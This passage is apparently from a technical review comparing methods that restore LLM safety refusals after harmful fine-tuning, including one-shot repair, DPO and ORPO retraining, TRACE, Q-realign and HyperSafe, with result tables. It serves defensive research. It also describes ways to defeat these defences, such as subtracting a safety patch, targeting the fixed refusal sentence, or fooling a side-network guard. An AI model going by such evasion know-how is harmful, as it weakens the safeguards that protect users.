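| 100 ShadowAlignment examples | 18 | 100 | 3 | 36 |
| 500 PureBad examples | 10 | 67 | 5 | 53 |
| 1,000 SafeRLHF examples | 11 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| PureBad and SAMSum | 11 | 47 | 2 | 24 |
| PureBad and SQL | 20 | 35 | 4 | 7 |
| PureBad and GSM8K | 12 | 33 | 1 | 40 |

The repair worked completely in one of twelve cases. It had almost no effect on the SafeRLHF data, while the original paper reports full recovery after the same number of harmful examples.

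The claim about task performance held up better. On mixed data, one-shot repair never lowered accuracy by more than a point. When the customer's data was harmless, five of the six results were also within a point of the undefended model's, but Llama's SQL accuracy fell from 81% to 19%. Li and colleagues don't explain this drop. They scored SQL by comparing the structure of the queries, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured word overlap, which would penalise a small formatting error much less. The stricter scoring can't fully explain the drop, because the same Llama model kept 75% accuracy on the mixed SQL data under that measure.

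The model, the repair example and the number of harmful examples don't explain Llama's results. Both papers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 100 to 1,000 harmful examples. Their repair examples were almost identical, and Zhang and colleagues had found that small changes to the wording hardly matter.

The customer's fine-tuning was probably much heavier in the re-test, where Li and colleagues updated every weight at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The one-shot paper doesn't give these settings for its harmful fine-tuning, but the task scores are indirect evidence of the difference. In the original experiments, harmless training on GSM8K raised Llama's accuracy from 76.7% to 84.9%. In the re-test, Llama scored only 55% after training on the same task, which fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning had weakened its mathematical skills.

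Ten small steps may not be enough to reverse a change of that size. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that the repair makes only a limited correction. When they trained Qwen on the ShadowAlignment examples for 30 epochs instead of five, the safety rate after repair fell from 36% to 23%. More repair steps might not help much either, because once the model reliably gives the one refusal it is training on, the loss is close to zero and there is little left to learn.

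The source of the harmful data may also matter. The three datasets in the re-test differ in both size and content, so either could explain the drop from 100% to 13% on Llama. Qwen's safety rate was higher after 500 PureBad examples than after 100 from ShadowAlignment.

The judges are another possible cause. Li and colleagues used classifiers that mark each answer as safe or unsafe, and these seem to be strict. They rated only 5% to 10% of an undefended model's answers safe after PureBad training, while a general-purpose language model used as a check counted 58% as refusals. A more lenient judge might therefore give one-shot repair better scores, but it would also improve the undefended model's scores, so the repair would not necessarily look more effective.

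Fine-tuning the same model on the same harmful data at several learning rates and then applying the one-shot repair to each version would settle much of this. Until someone does, the original result looks real but limited to fairly light fine-tuning.

### Retraining on hundreds of examples

A provider could instead retrain on a larger and more varied set of safe answers. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, April 2026) compares six training methods for this purpose. In its scenario, a company wants to host a model from an untrusted source but doesn't know how an attacker may have trained it.

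Four of the methods teach the model to imitate safe answers. These are LoRA; QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model compressed to 4 bits per weight; AdaLoRA, which gives more important matrices a higher rank; and IA3, which only rescales some of the model's internal signals. The other two, DPO and ORPO, use pairs of safe and unsafe answers. DPO minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y_s)/π₀(y_s)) − log(π(y_u)/π₀(y_u))]),

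where y_s is the safe answer, y_u the unsafe one, π an answer's probability under the model in training and π₀ its probability under the starting model. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss falls as the safe answer becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one. ORPO combines a similar comparison with ordinary imitation of the safe answer.

The researchers used each method first to make Llama 3.1 8B unsafe with 390 harmful questions, and then to repair it with 950 examples from the safe-rlhf dataset. They tested the models on 1,900 other questions, and three automatic judges voted on each answer. Before this training, the model's harmful score was 35.1. The utility column shows the change in average accuracy on four tests of knowledge, arithmetic, reading and common sense.

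| Attacker's method | Harmful score before repair | Change in points, LoRA repair | ORPO repair | DPO repair | Utility change, DPO repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 73.6 | −31 | −32 | 0 | −11.9 |
| QLoRA | 68.2 | −26 | −28 | +2 | −4.0 |
| AdaLoRA | 76.0 | −35 | −35 | −76 | −9.9 |
| IA3 | 52.0 | −9 | −15 | −52 | −8.5 |
| DPO | 41.5 | +5 | −2 | −37 | −4.3 |
| ORPO | 75.8 | −34 | −38 | −76 | −8.7 |

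DPO restored refusals the most on average, but it either removed nearly all the harmful answers or had no effect. It failed on the models trained with LoRA and QLoRA, which are popular, need little compute, and might well be an attacker's choice. It also damaged general ability the most, with an average loss of 7.9 points, compared with 2.5 for LoRA. Zhang and colleagues call the loss "slight" in their summary, which seems to understate it.

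The paper attributes DPO's advantage to the data. The preferred answers in safe-rlhf are varied and only need to be safer than the alternatives, so a model that imitates them may pick up their wording without learning a general preference for safety. DPO trains directly on the comparison between answers. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for DPO's failure against LoRA. The dataset also mattered a great deal. With 500 examples from another dataset, hh-rlhf, DPO lowered the ORPO-trained model's harmful score by only 11 points instead of 76.

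Retraining sometimes made a safe model less safe. Google's Gemma 2 9B started with a harmful score of only 2.2, and the four imitation methods barely weakened its safety. Retraining these still mostly safe models with ORPO on safe-rlhf raised their harmful scores by 32 to 40 points. The reason may be that many preferred answers in the dataset engage with the question, and imitating them taught Gemma to answer requests it used to refuse. A provider that retrains every model as a precaution could therefore make safe models less safe. The single example in one-shot repair is an explicit refusal, which should make this failure less likely.

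### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

Many people may modify the same model on an open platform, so Zhang and colleagues also alternated attack and repair on Llama 3.1 8B for five rounds, using ORPO for both. The harmful score after each attack tended to fall from one round to the next, while the score after each repair tended to rise, so both kinds of training became less effective. General ability declined modestly.

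With hh-rlhf as the repair data, the first repair lowered the harmful score only from 74 to 63. The score then stayed at about 77 through further attacks and repairs. Repair worked best when it reused the attacker's questions with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, which trained the model towards explicit refusals. Even then, the repair did not exactly reverse the attack, and its effect weakened over the rounds.

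The experiment covers one model and one training method, so the pattern may not hold for others. If it does, a provider that repairs a customer's model after every fine-tuning job and starts the next job from the repaired model may find that each repair restores a little less than the last. Starting each job from the original aligned model would avoid this, but would mean repeating the customer's earlier training.

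## TRACE: one safety patch learned in advance for all users

One-shot repair is quick, but the provider still has to retrain every customer's model. With TRACE, the provider does the training in advance. It trains one LoRA patch φ for each base model, then adds that patch at full strength to every model that customers fine-tune from that base:

θ_repaired = θ_ft + φ.

RESTA adds its safety vector in the same way, but calculates it without testing whether it restores refusals in other models or preserves their task performance. Li and colleagues train their patch to do both, using simulated versions of customers' models.

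TRACE assumes a service in which the provider updates all the weights and the customer chooses the data, the number of epochs and the learning rate. The provider can't know in advance how far a customer's model will move from the base, so the patch has to work after both light and heavy fine-tuning.

### The alternating procedure

The provider needs three sets of examples. The harmful set has 5,000 harmful requests and answers from BeaverTails, and the ordinary set has 5,000 general instructions and answers from WizardLM. The refusal set pairs the harmful requests with the same answer, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request."

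Training alternates between two steps. The provider first switches the patch off and updates the base model's weights, as a customer with partly harmful data would:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(θₜ₋₁; harmful batch, ordinary batch).

L is the usual fine-tuning loss and η the learning rate. The resulting model, θₜ, is slightly more willing to answer harmful requests. The provider then freezes θₜ, switches the patch on and updates only the patch:

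φₜ = φₜ₋₁ − η′ ∇L(θₜ + φₜ₋₁; refusal batch, ordinary batch).

Here η′ is the patch's learning rate. The next round of simulated fine-tuning continues from θₜ without the patch, so the underlying model keeps getting worse while the patch learns to compensate. At the end, the provider discards the damaged model and keeps the patch.

Both steps use the ordinary examples. In the first, they make the simulated model more like one that is also learning a task. In the second, their loss penalises a patch that disturbs ordinary answers, and it counts twice as much as the refusal loss.

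An invented example shows why a path of worsening models might help. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests whenever some internal score is above 0. The aligned model's score is 3, and fine-tuning by three customers lowers it to 1, −2 and −5. A patch fitted to the second model might add 3, which would raise the scores to 4, 1 and −2 and leave the third model unsafe. To work on all three, a patch would have to add more than 5. The ordinary examples help keep the patch from making the model refuse harmless requests.

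In this simple picture, a provider could get the same result by training only on the most damaged model. Li and colleagues tried that with Llama, and it failed completely. The table gives safety rates after fine-tuning on three harmful datasets:

| Patch | ShadowAlignment | PureBad | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| Trained on the final damaged model only | 16 | 9 | 10 |
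| Trained along the whole path | 100 | 100 | 100 |

They explain that the patch overfits to one level of damage, and that a low-rank patch has too little capacity to find the right directions from a single model. Capacity can't be the whole reason, because the successful patch has the same rank. Perhaps a patch trained on one frozen model can rely on features specific to that model, while one trained on a changing model has to use features that all the versions share. The original ability to recognise harmful requests could be one of these, since the NLSR experiments suggested that it survives fine-tuning.

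The procedure also never returns to the lightly damaged models from early in the path, so the patch could in principle stop working on them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that alternating the steps only approximates training on all stages of damage at once.

The patch is trained for ten rounds by default, each containing many pairs of steps, but both models reached high safety rates on PureBad in fewer. After one round, the safety rate was 100% for Qwen and 75.7% for Llama. Llama's rate rose to 97.8% after three rounds and was above 99% from the fourth onwards.

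### Results on harmful, harmless and mixed data

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B on three harmful datasets, three ordinary tasks and mixtures of the two. They then tested TRACE, RESTA, Safe LoRA, Safe Delta and one-shot repair on the same fine-tuned models.

After purely harmful fine-tuning, TRACE raised the safety rate to 100% in all six cases, from between 2% and 18%. After harmless fine-tuning, it changed task accuracy by at most half a point. Mixed data gave these results:

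| Model and task | Safety rate, undefended | Safety rate, TRACE | Accuracy, undefended | Change in accuracy with TRACE, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SAMSum | 11 | 100 | 47 | −0.6 |
| Llama, SQL | 20 | 98 | 76 | +1.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 12 | 100 | 40 | −0.1 |
| Qwen, SAMSum | 2 | 98 | 50 | −0.1 |
| Qwen, SQL | 4 | 94 | 77 | +0.8 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 1 | 100 | 59 | −1.7 |

TRACE was the most consistent method in the comparison, but its abstract slightly overstates the results by claiming that it "consistently dominates" the tradeoff between safety and task performance. For Qwen on the mixed GSM8K data, Safe Delta also reached 100% safety, with 78% accuracy compared with 57% for TRACE. TRACE barely changes the capabilities of the customer's fine-tuned model, so it leaves almost all of any damage that fine-tuning did to earlier skills. Li and colleagues argue that a repair shouldn't change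 task accuracy unpredictably in either direction. That seems right for a provider that can't test every model, because Safe Delta's effect on accuracy varied widely.

The patch also worked on data quite different from its training examples. It was trained to preserve answers to general instructions, but it also preserved the model's performance on summaries, database queries and arithmetic. The results were just as good on the two other harmful datasets as on SafeRLHF, which is closely related to BeaverTails, the source of the patch's harmful examples.

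The choice of judge probably matters less here than for most repairs, because the patch is trained to produce a short, explicit refusal that almost any judge would mark safe.

Li and colleagues also increased the customer's training from five epochs to 30, more than the 5 to 20 they say commercial services typically allow. The lowest safety rate was 98.7%, for Llama on SafeRLHF, and accuracy on the ordinary tasks stayed within 1.6 points of the undefended model's. This is strong evidence that one patch can work for different amounts of training. But this test did not vary the learning rate, which customers also control in this scenario. It would be useful to test high learning rates too, because they defeated several earlier defences in the Antidote experiments.

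### Using the patch in older merging methods

A provider can also replace the safety vector in an older method with TRACE's patch. When Li and colleagues made this swap in RESTA, its accuracy at high strength rose from 6.3% to 46.3%, and its safety rate also improved. TRACE alone did better, with a safety rate of 99.7% and an accuracy of 50.4%.

RESTA with TRACE's patch at a strength of 1 should be the same calculation as TRACE, so the 46.3% result presumably comes from a higher strength. If so, making the patch too strong lowers accuracy by about four points, while making RESTA's own vector too strong lowers it by about 44. This suggests that the older methods' main weakness is the vector they add rather than how they choose its strength.

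The patch also improved Safe Delta and EnchTable. EnchTable adjusts the strength of a safety vector for each customer's model. Even with the patch, Safe Delta did worse than TRACE alone, apparently because it altered parts of the patch to protect the customer's task, even though the patch did little harm to that task.

Safe LoRA did no better with TRACE's patch than with an ordinary safety vector. At a safety rate of 60%, its accuracy was about 38% with either. Safe LoRA uses the vector only to decide which parts of the customer's change to keep, and never adds it to the model. TRACE's patch evidently works by adding something new to the model, and is no better than an ordinary safety vector as a guide to what to remove.

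It is less clear why the patch interferes so little with customers' tasks. An earlier version of the paper described the patch as "disentangled" from the customer's changes and reported a 78% drop in a measure of their overlap. The current version presents limited interference as a goal of the training and offers only a hypothesis about the geometry behind it. The more cautious wording seems justified, especially since Ponkshe and colleagues found that safety and useful skills share many directions in the weights. TRACE may not need separate directions. A LoRA patch changes a layer's output by BAx, which depends on the input x, so training could make that change large for harmful requests and small for others.

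### Cost, and other reusable patches

Training the patch for Llama took 1,245 seconds on a machine with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs. Adding it to a customer's model took 0.41 seconds. RESTA needed only 140 seconds of preparation but 6.7 seconds per customer, so TRACE would take less time overall from the 176th customer onwards. One-shot repair needed no preparation but took 15 seconds per customer, so TRACE would take less time overall from the 86th. These differences are small for a large service. The provider saves more by not having to generate and score answers to find the right strength for each customer.

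Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, also train a reusable adapter for each model family, but they adjust it for every customer. They slightly damage an aligned model's safety and train LoRA updates that make the damaged model imitate the original. They then keep the updates in layers that respond more strongly to harmful text than to harmless text. For each customer's model, the update in layer ℓ becomes

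ΔW_ℓ = α_ℓ ΔW_safe,ℓ,

where the provider uses a few examples to learn a single number, α_ℓ, for each selected layer. If the saved update for one weight is 0.20 and α is 1.5, the repair adds 0.30 to that weight.

Across five models and four ordinary tasks, SafeGene lowered the average attack success rate by 11.5 percentage points and barely changed accuracy. The improvement was much smaller for Llama 3 8B, at 3 to 8 points depending on the task. After this model was fine-tuned on SST2, SafeGene lowered its attack success rate on BeaverTails requests only from 49.5% to 47.9%. The results show that a patch learned from one damaged model can have some effect, at least when the provider adjusts it for each customer. They can't establish whether SafeGene or TRACE is better, because Wang and colleagues used different models, tests and judges from the TRACE experiments.

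SLDR, the two-layer repair by Zhang and colleagues, differs more from TRACE because the provider trains it separately for each customer and applies it only to some requests. SLDR compares the model's internal representation of each request with those of known harmful and harmless prompts, and uses the repair if the request is more similar on average to the harmful ones. Most of the customer's ordinary requests therefore go to the unrepaired model, which protects accuracy, but a harmful request that looks harmless goes there too. TRACE's patch is always on, so it also applies to those harmful requests, but any side effects apply to every request.

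### Limits and outside evidence

A TRACE patch works only with the base model it came from, because its numbers correspond to particular weights in that model. A provider needs a new patch for each model it offers, and probably for each new version. Training a patch takes 21 minutes, so this is a minor inconvenience for models of the size tested. Li and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion weights in their main experiments and leave larger ones to future work. They also expect the patch to fail after sufficiently long harmful training.

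The provider must also keep the weights and the patch private. The repair adds the patch to the weights, so a customer who had both could subtract the patch and recover the unsafe model exactly. A customer with only the repaired weights could fine-tune them again. TRACE therefore suits a hosted service much better than open-weight models that people download.

A more serious gap is adaptive attacks, in which a customer designs the training data to defeat the patch. Li and colleagues leave these to future work, but argue that customers have little information for designing such an attack because they can't see the patch or the weights. This may make an attack harder without preventing it, since a customer can still upload a dataset, question the finished model, and try again with different data. A customer could also target the fixed refusal sentence, for example by training the model to begin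 with it and then answer the harmful request anyway.

The main tests also include no harmless requests that sound dangerous. Good accuracy on summaries, database queries and school arithmetic is little evidence of whether the repaired model would refuse a nurse's question about lethal doses. The patch learns to give the same flat refusal to thousands of harmful requests, and WizardLM's general instructions may contain few harmless requests that resemble them.

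Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested another one-patch-per-base method on models that other people had fine-tuned and published. Their method, SDA, finds a direction v by subtracting the aligned model's average internal state on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. It then changes each selected weight matrix W by

ΔW = λv(vᵀW),

where λ is a fixed strength. This amplifies the part of the layer's output that lies along v. On four models derived from Llama 3.1 8B, the patch raised the average safety score by only 1.3 points, from 66.0 to 67.2 after rounding, and increased refusals of harmless requests by 4.4 points. These models had not lost safety on average, so there was little for the patch to restore.

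Real fine-tuned models vary in how they respond to the same patch. Among eight models related to Llama 3.2 1B, one SDA patch improved the average score across safety, cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability, but made three of the models worse overall. These results don't show how TRACE would do on the same models, because SDA calculates its patch without training it on damaged models. But public models would be a harder test for TRACE than its main tests, which used models that Li and colleagues had fine-tuned themselves, mostly with the same settings.

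SDA and SLDR, both published later in 2026, do not include TRACE in their comparisons. Seth and colleagues warn that researchers typically test a repair on models they damaged themselves, using their own judge and their own versions of competing methods. TRACE was tested on public datasets and two model families, which lessens this concern, but no outside team appears to have reproduced its results yet.

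## Q-realign and HyperSafe: repair during compression and at answer time

Q-realign and HyperSafe, both from 2026, don't change the customer's fine-tuning run. Q-realign restores refusals while the provider compresses the fine-tuned model for deployment. HyperSafe adds a small classifier that checks each request as it arrives, without changing the model's weights.

### Storing weights in fewer bits

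Providers often store each weight as a 16-bit number. Post-training quantisation rounds a finished model's weights to fewer bits, which saves memory and usually makes the model faster. Q-realign builds on a scheme from *OmniQuant* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2023). With N bits, it replaces a weight w with the whole number

q = clamp(round(w/h) + z, 0, 2ᴺ − 1), where h = (γ·max − β·min)/(2ᴺ − 1).

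Here max and min are the largest and smallest weights in the group, h is the gap between neighbouring values, and z is the code for zero. The clamp moves any code outside the allowed range to the nearest end. To use the weight, the model calculates h(q − z). The settings γ and β, between 0 and 1, shrink the range.

Suppose a group has four weights and the provider stores each in 2 bits, which allow only four values:

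| Original weight | Stored value, full range (γ = β = 1) | Stored value, half range (γ = β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Halving the range stores 0.3 more accurately but clips the two extreme weights. For each layer, OmniQuant learns γ, β, and factors that scale the inputs down and the weights up by the same amount. It normally sets all of these to keep the layer's output close to the original.

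Compression itself can weaken refusals. In *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), three 8-bit methods guided by ten harmless examples raised Llama 2 7B Chat's attack success rate from 0.3% to between 15% and 42%. With ten harmful examples, the rate rose to between 65% and 83%. All three methods also fine-tune the model, so rounding may not be the main cause of the increase. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes the evidence on post-training quantisation as inconclusive, and cites one study in which moderate compression may have improved resistance to jailbreaks.

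### How Q-realign chooses the settings

In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) first examined the internal activity of Llama 2 7B Chat. In the aligned model's middle and later layers, harmful and harmless requests formed clearly separate groups. Fine-tuning moved the groups closer together and scattered the harmful requests more widely. The researchers also had the model answer directly from its intermediate layers. From about layer 20 onward, the aligned model refused nearly every harmful request. After fine-tuning on data with a larger share of harmful examples, it refused fewer than 20% even at layer 30.

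Q-realign tries to separate the groups again. For each layer of the aligned model, the provider trains a simple linear classifier on 500 harmless requests from Alpaca and 500 harmful ones from BeaverTails, holding back a fifth for testing. The classifier scores a request as v·a + b, where a is the layer's activity averaged over the request's tokens and v and b are learned, and labels the request harmful if the score is positive. Training takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and the provider can reuse the classifiers for every customer who starts from that model.

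The provider then compresses the customer's model layer by layer, choosing the quantisation settings that minimise one of two losses for each example:

- For a harmless request: ‖Wa − Ŵâ‖², where W is the layer's weights and hats mark quantised values. This keeps the layer's output the same.
- For a harmful request: λ log(1 + exp(−(v·â + b))). This pushes the request further onto the harmful side of the classifier's boundary.

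A harmful request that scores −1 has a loss of 1.31 before multiplying by λ. Raising the score to 2 reduces the loss to 0.13. By default, this step uses 150 harmful and 50 harmless requests, and doesn't need answers to them.

Without rounding, the learned scaling factors cancel out exactly, so the repair has to come from clipping and rounding errors. In effect, Q-realign looks for compression errors that barely affect harmless requests but make harmful ones easier for the model to recognise. Using 8 bits allows 256 values, which keeps ordinary rounding errors small, so clipping probably accounts for much of the repair, though the paper doesn't test the two separately.

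### Q-realign's results and running time

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned three models with LoRA, then compressed their weights and activations to 8 bits. They took the test requests from AdvBench, which was not the source of the harmful requests used in the repair. The most informative comparison is with PTST, in which the provider fine-tunes without a safety prompt and adds one when the model answers requests. All figures are averages of three runs, and the last four rows use a 10% harmful share.

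| Model and data | Harmful score, undefended | PTST | Q-realign | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca, no harmful data | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 48.4 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca, 10% harmful | 44.2 | 15.0 | 8.7 | 48.3 | 47.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca, 20% harmful | 51.0 | 19.6 | 11.0 | 47.9 | 47.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, SST2 | 56.5 | 18.7 | 12.7 | 94.1 | 93.0 |
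| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 21.5 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 27.3 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Alpaca | 67.1 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 68.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 60.4 | 13.7 | 5.8 | 74.3 | 72.8 |

Q-realign had the lowest harmful score in every test, and its largest accuracy loss was 2.3 points, on Gemma 2. The accuracy figures for Alpaca come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so they are weak evidence of whether the model kept what it learned from Alpaca's instructions. The SST2 and GSM8K results are better evidence of whether the model kept what it learned in fine-tuning, and accuracy there fell by about a point or less.

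PTST, which only adds a safety prompt, lowered the average harmful score from 37.3 to 12.7 across the five shares of harmful data tested on Alpaca. Q-realign lowered it to 7.6, so the prompt alone achieved 83% of Q-realign's reduction, with no extra GPU time. A provider could easily use both, but the published comparisons don't include the combination.

Q-realign took 1.4 hours for a 7-billion-weight model on an Nvidia A6000, or about 40 minutes on the faster RTX 4090. It needed only 7 GB of memory because it handles one layer at a time. Antidote takes two and a half minutes, but for a provider that plans to compress the model anyway, only the time Q-realign adds to compression matters. Shao and colleagues report that ordinary OmniQuant takes from 1 to 16 hours on an A100 for Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion weights. The learned settings become part of the compressed weights, so they don't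 slow the model's answers.

More aggressive compression, with 4-bit weights and activations, lowered the harmful score to a misleadingly good 2.9, but accuracy dropped to 28.4% and the answers became less coherent. Using only harmful requests to choose the settings also produced a very low score and incoherent text. Tan and colleagues rightly discount both results. Depending on the judge, a broken model can apparently be rated very safe or, as in the Panacea noise test, very unsafe.

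The paper doesn't measure over-refusal, but tests of similar classifiers suggest that its method may also over-refuse. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) made harmful requests harmless without changing their structure, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread". Classifiers trained on the original requests accepted only 8% to 37% of the edited ones. In another test, using Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier trained on Alpaca and a BeaverTails test set was 99.5% accurate on held-out requests from the same sources, but recognised only 29% of harmful requests from HarmBench and 42% from AdvBench.

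Q-realign's boundary may therefore depend partly on phrasing. Its good results on AdvBench show that pushing requests across this boundary restores refusals for requests outside BeaverTails too. But harmless requests worded like harmful ones might also cross it, and 50 ordinary Alpaca requests may not be enough to prevent that.

### HyperSafe: generating a classifier for each model

HyperSafe's classifier, called a safe side network, runs alongside the fine-tuned model and reads its internal activity. It has 12 small layers and 3% to 4% as many weights as the model. For each request it calculates a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below 0.5, the fine-tuned model answers as usual; otherwise the user gets a refusal.

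Fine-tuning changes internal activity differently in each model, so one fixed classifier may not suit them all. Suppose harmful requests produce an internal signal above 1 in one customer's model and above 3 in another's. A classifier with a fixed cut-off of 2 would miss some harmful requests to the first model and block harmless requests to the second.

To adapt HyperSafe's classifier, the provider first runs 50 sample requests through the customer's model and records a "fingerprint", a layer-by-layer summary of how fine-tuning has changed the model's activity. A second network, called a hypernetwork, then converts the fingerprint into the weights of a side network. This takes less than a minute on one GPU and requires no further training.

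HyperSafe's developers did the training in advance. They fine-tuned models on 18 ordinary datasets and trained a side network for each model, using about 7,000 harmful BeaverTails requests and harmless requests from that model's dataset. They then trained the hypernetwork, which has about 230 million weights, to produce a suitable side network from each model's fingerprint. They tested it on models fine-tuned on four other datasets, and repeated this with different splits to cover 12 datasets in all.

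| Average over 12 models | Llama 3 8B, aligned | Undefended | HyperSafe | Qwen2 7B, aligned | Undefended | HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, BeaverTails | 4.0 | 22.4 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 19.2 | 0.1 |
| Harmful score, AdvBench | 0.2 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| Harmful score, HEx-PHI | 4.0 | 22.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 30.8 | 0.1 |
| Task accuracy | 47.7 | 69.3 | 68.5 | 53.4 | 73.0 | 72.8 |

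HyperSafe lowered average harmful scores from between 19% and 31% to almost zero, and no individual model scored above 0.7%. Average task accuracy stayed within one point of the undefended model's. In the same tests, one-shot repair also made Llama much safer, but its average accuracy fell to 54.0%. Its accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 86.6% to 18.8%.

All 22 datasets were ordinary, so HyperSafe repaired only damage from harmless fine-tuning. Q-realign's test was harder, with up to 20% harmful data. A malicious customer might also try to mislead the side network by training a model whose activity on harmful requests resembles its activity on harmless ones.

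The hypernetwork also works less well for kinds of fine-tuning missing from its training data. When the developers left out all the instruction-following datasets, the average harmful score on four test models rose from 0.05% to 4.88%. But side networks generated for LoRA models worked equally well, unchanged, on fully fine-tuned versions of the same models, so the classifier may not have to match each model very closely. The ablations don't test one shared side network for all customers, which would show how much the fingerprints contribute.

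HyperSafe's advantage over Llama Guard 4, Meta's separate 12-billion-weight safety classifier, is smaller than the published comparison suggests. The published BeaverTails figures are 53.6% for Llama Guard and 0.1% for HyperSafe. But the undefended Llama models gave harmful answers to only 22.4% of these requests on average, and adding a filter can't increase that, so the 53.6% must be the share of requests that Llama Guard failed to flag. HyperSafe's 0.1% is the share that received harmful answers. On AdvBench, Llama Guard missed 6.5% of requests. If the undefended model gave harmful answers to those at the same rate as to the rest, about 1.5% of all requests would get harmful answers.

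### Repairing a model and guarding it

Q-realign repairs the model itself. HyperSafe makes the system safer only by keeping harmful requests from reaching the fine-tuned model, which would still answer them as readily as before. SLDR, the two-layer repair described earlier, combines the two approaches by changing the model's behaviour only for requests that look harmful.

When a guard misses a harmful request, the result depends on the model behind it. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its guard misses 5% of the harmful ones, so five reach the model. An undefended model that answers 80% of harmful requests unsafely would give four harmful answers a day, while a repaired model with a harmful score of 10 would give one every two days on average. A provider could therefore benefit from using both a guard and a repaired model.

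If the same guard wrongly flags 2% of the harmless requests, it also refuses 198 of them. HyperSafe doesn't report over-refusal on harmless requests that sound dangerous, but its accuracy results give some indication. Requests that the guard accepts go to the unchanged model, so lost accuracy should come mainly from false refusals. For Llama, accuracy on news classification fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, which suggests that HyperSafe refused roughly 4% of the articles, perhaps because many news stories mention violence. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, the score fell from 37.8 to 34.4. Using only ten sample requests for the fingerprint made the side network refuse even more harmless requests.

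Guards of this kind have difficulty with unfamiliar requests. Wang and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests containing alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested classifiers on datasets that were not used to train them. Adding a short instruction to classify the request improved detection in 22 of 27 cases. Even so, with false alarms limited to 1% of harmless requests, David and Fomin put the detection rate in the range of the 43% reported in an earlier study. HyperSafe detected far more harmful requests from unfamiliar sources, but its false alarm rate on such sources is unknown.

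HyperSafe should add little delay, although its developers don't report response times. The side network checks every request, but it switches off while the model writes an ordinary answer, so the computation per token stays the same. Llama Guard, by contrast, needs a full pass through a second large model.

When the provider controls the service, a guard is easier to correct than a repaired model. The provider can replace a faulty guard or change its threshold without altering the customer's model, while correcting a bad repair means going back to the original fine-tuned weights and compressing them again.

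Releasing the weights removes most of these advantages. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users with a model's weights can trivially disable external safety tools. Anyone who downloaded a model protected by HyperSafe could run it without the side network and get the same harmful answers as before. Even a cooperative user would have to install the side network. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that developers using its open-weight models may need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own services.

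Q-realign's repair would remain in the released weights, and users could not exactly recover the unsafe model from them because rounding discards information. However, Casper and colleagues argue that enough further fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Compression may make this easier, since *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* reports that quantised models lose their safety training substantially more readily during fine-tuning than full-precision ones.

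## The reported gains and losses side by side

*HyperSafe* (2026) reports harmful scores below 1%, while Antidote's scores were above 60% on all four tasks in Huang and colleagues' tests. This gap doesn't measure how much better HyperSafe is, because its models were safer before repair. They had only harmless fine-tuning and gave unsafe answers to 19% to 31% of requests, compared with 74% to 80% for the models Antidote was used to repair.

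### One defence with three different scores

Vaccine, the method that Targeted Vaccine adapts, is the easiest case to trace because many researchers use it as a rival. These three results are all for SST2:

| Tested by | Starting model | Harmful share | Training examples | Learning rate | Undefended | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (Antidote) | Llama 2 7B, 5,000 safety examples | 10% | 5,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 79.0 | 80.0 |
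| Yi and colleagues (NLSR) | Llama 3 8B, aligned with DPO | 5% | 1,000 | Not stated | 56.6 | 58.8 |
| Liu and colleagues (Targeted Vaccine) | Llama 2 7B, 2,000 safety examples | 10% | 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 30.9 | 23.8 |

The harmful share explains part of the difference. When Yi and colleagues raised it to 10%, which Huang and colleagues used, the undefended score rose to 67.9 and Vaccine's to 68.2. This closes about half the gap between the two papers' undefended scores.

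The number of examples and the learning rate explain little of the gap between Huang and colleagues' undefended score and Liu and colleagues', at least for the model Huang and colleagues used. Cutting the customer's data from 5,000 examples to 1,000 lowered Huang and colleagues' undefended score only from 79.4 to 76.9. Lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, in a test on GSM8K, raised it from 77.8 to 80.1. Neither change brought the score close to the 30.9 that Liu and colleagues found with the same base model.

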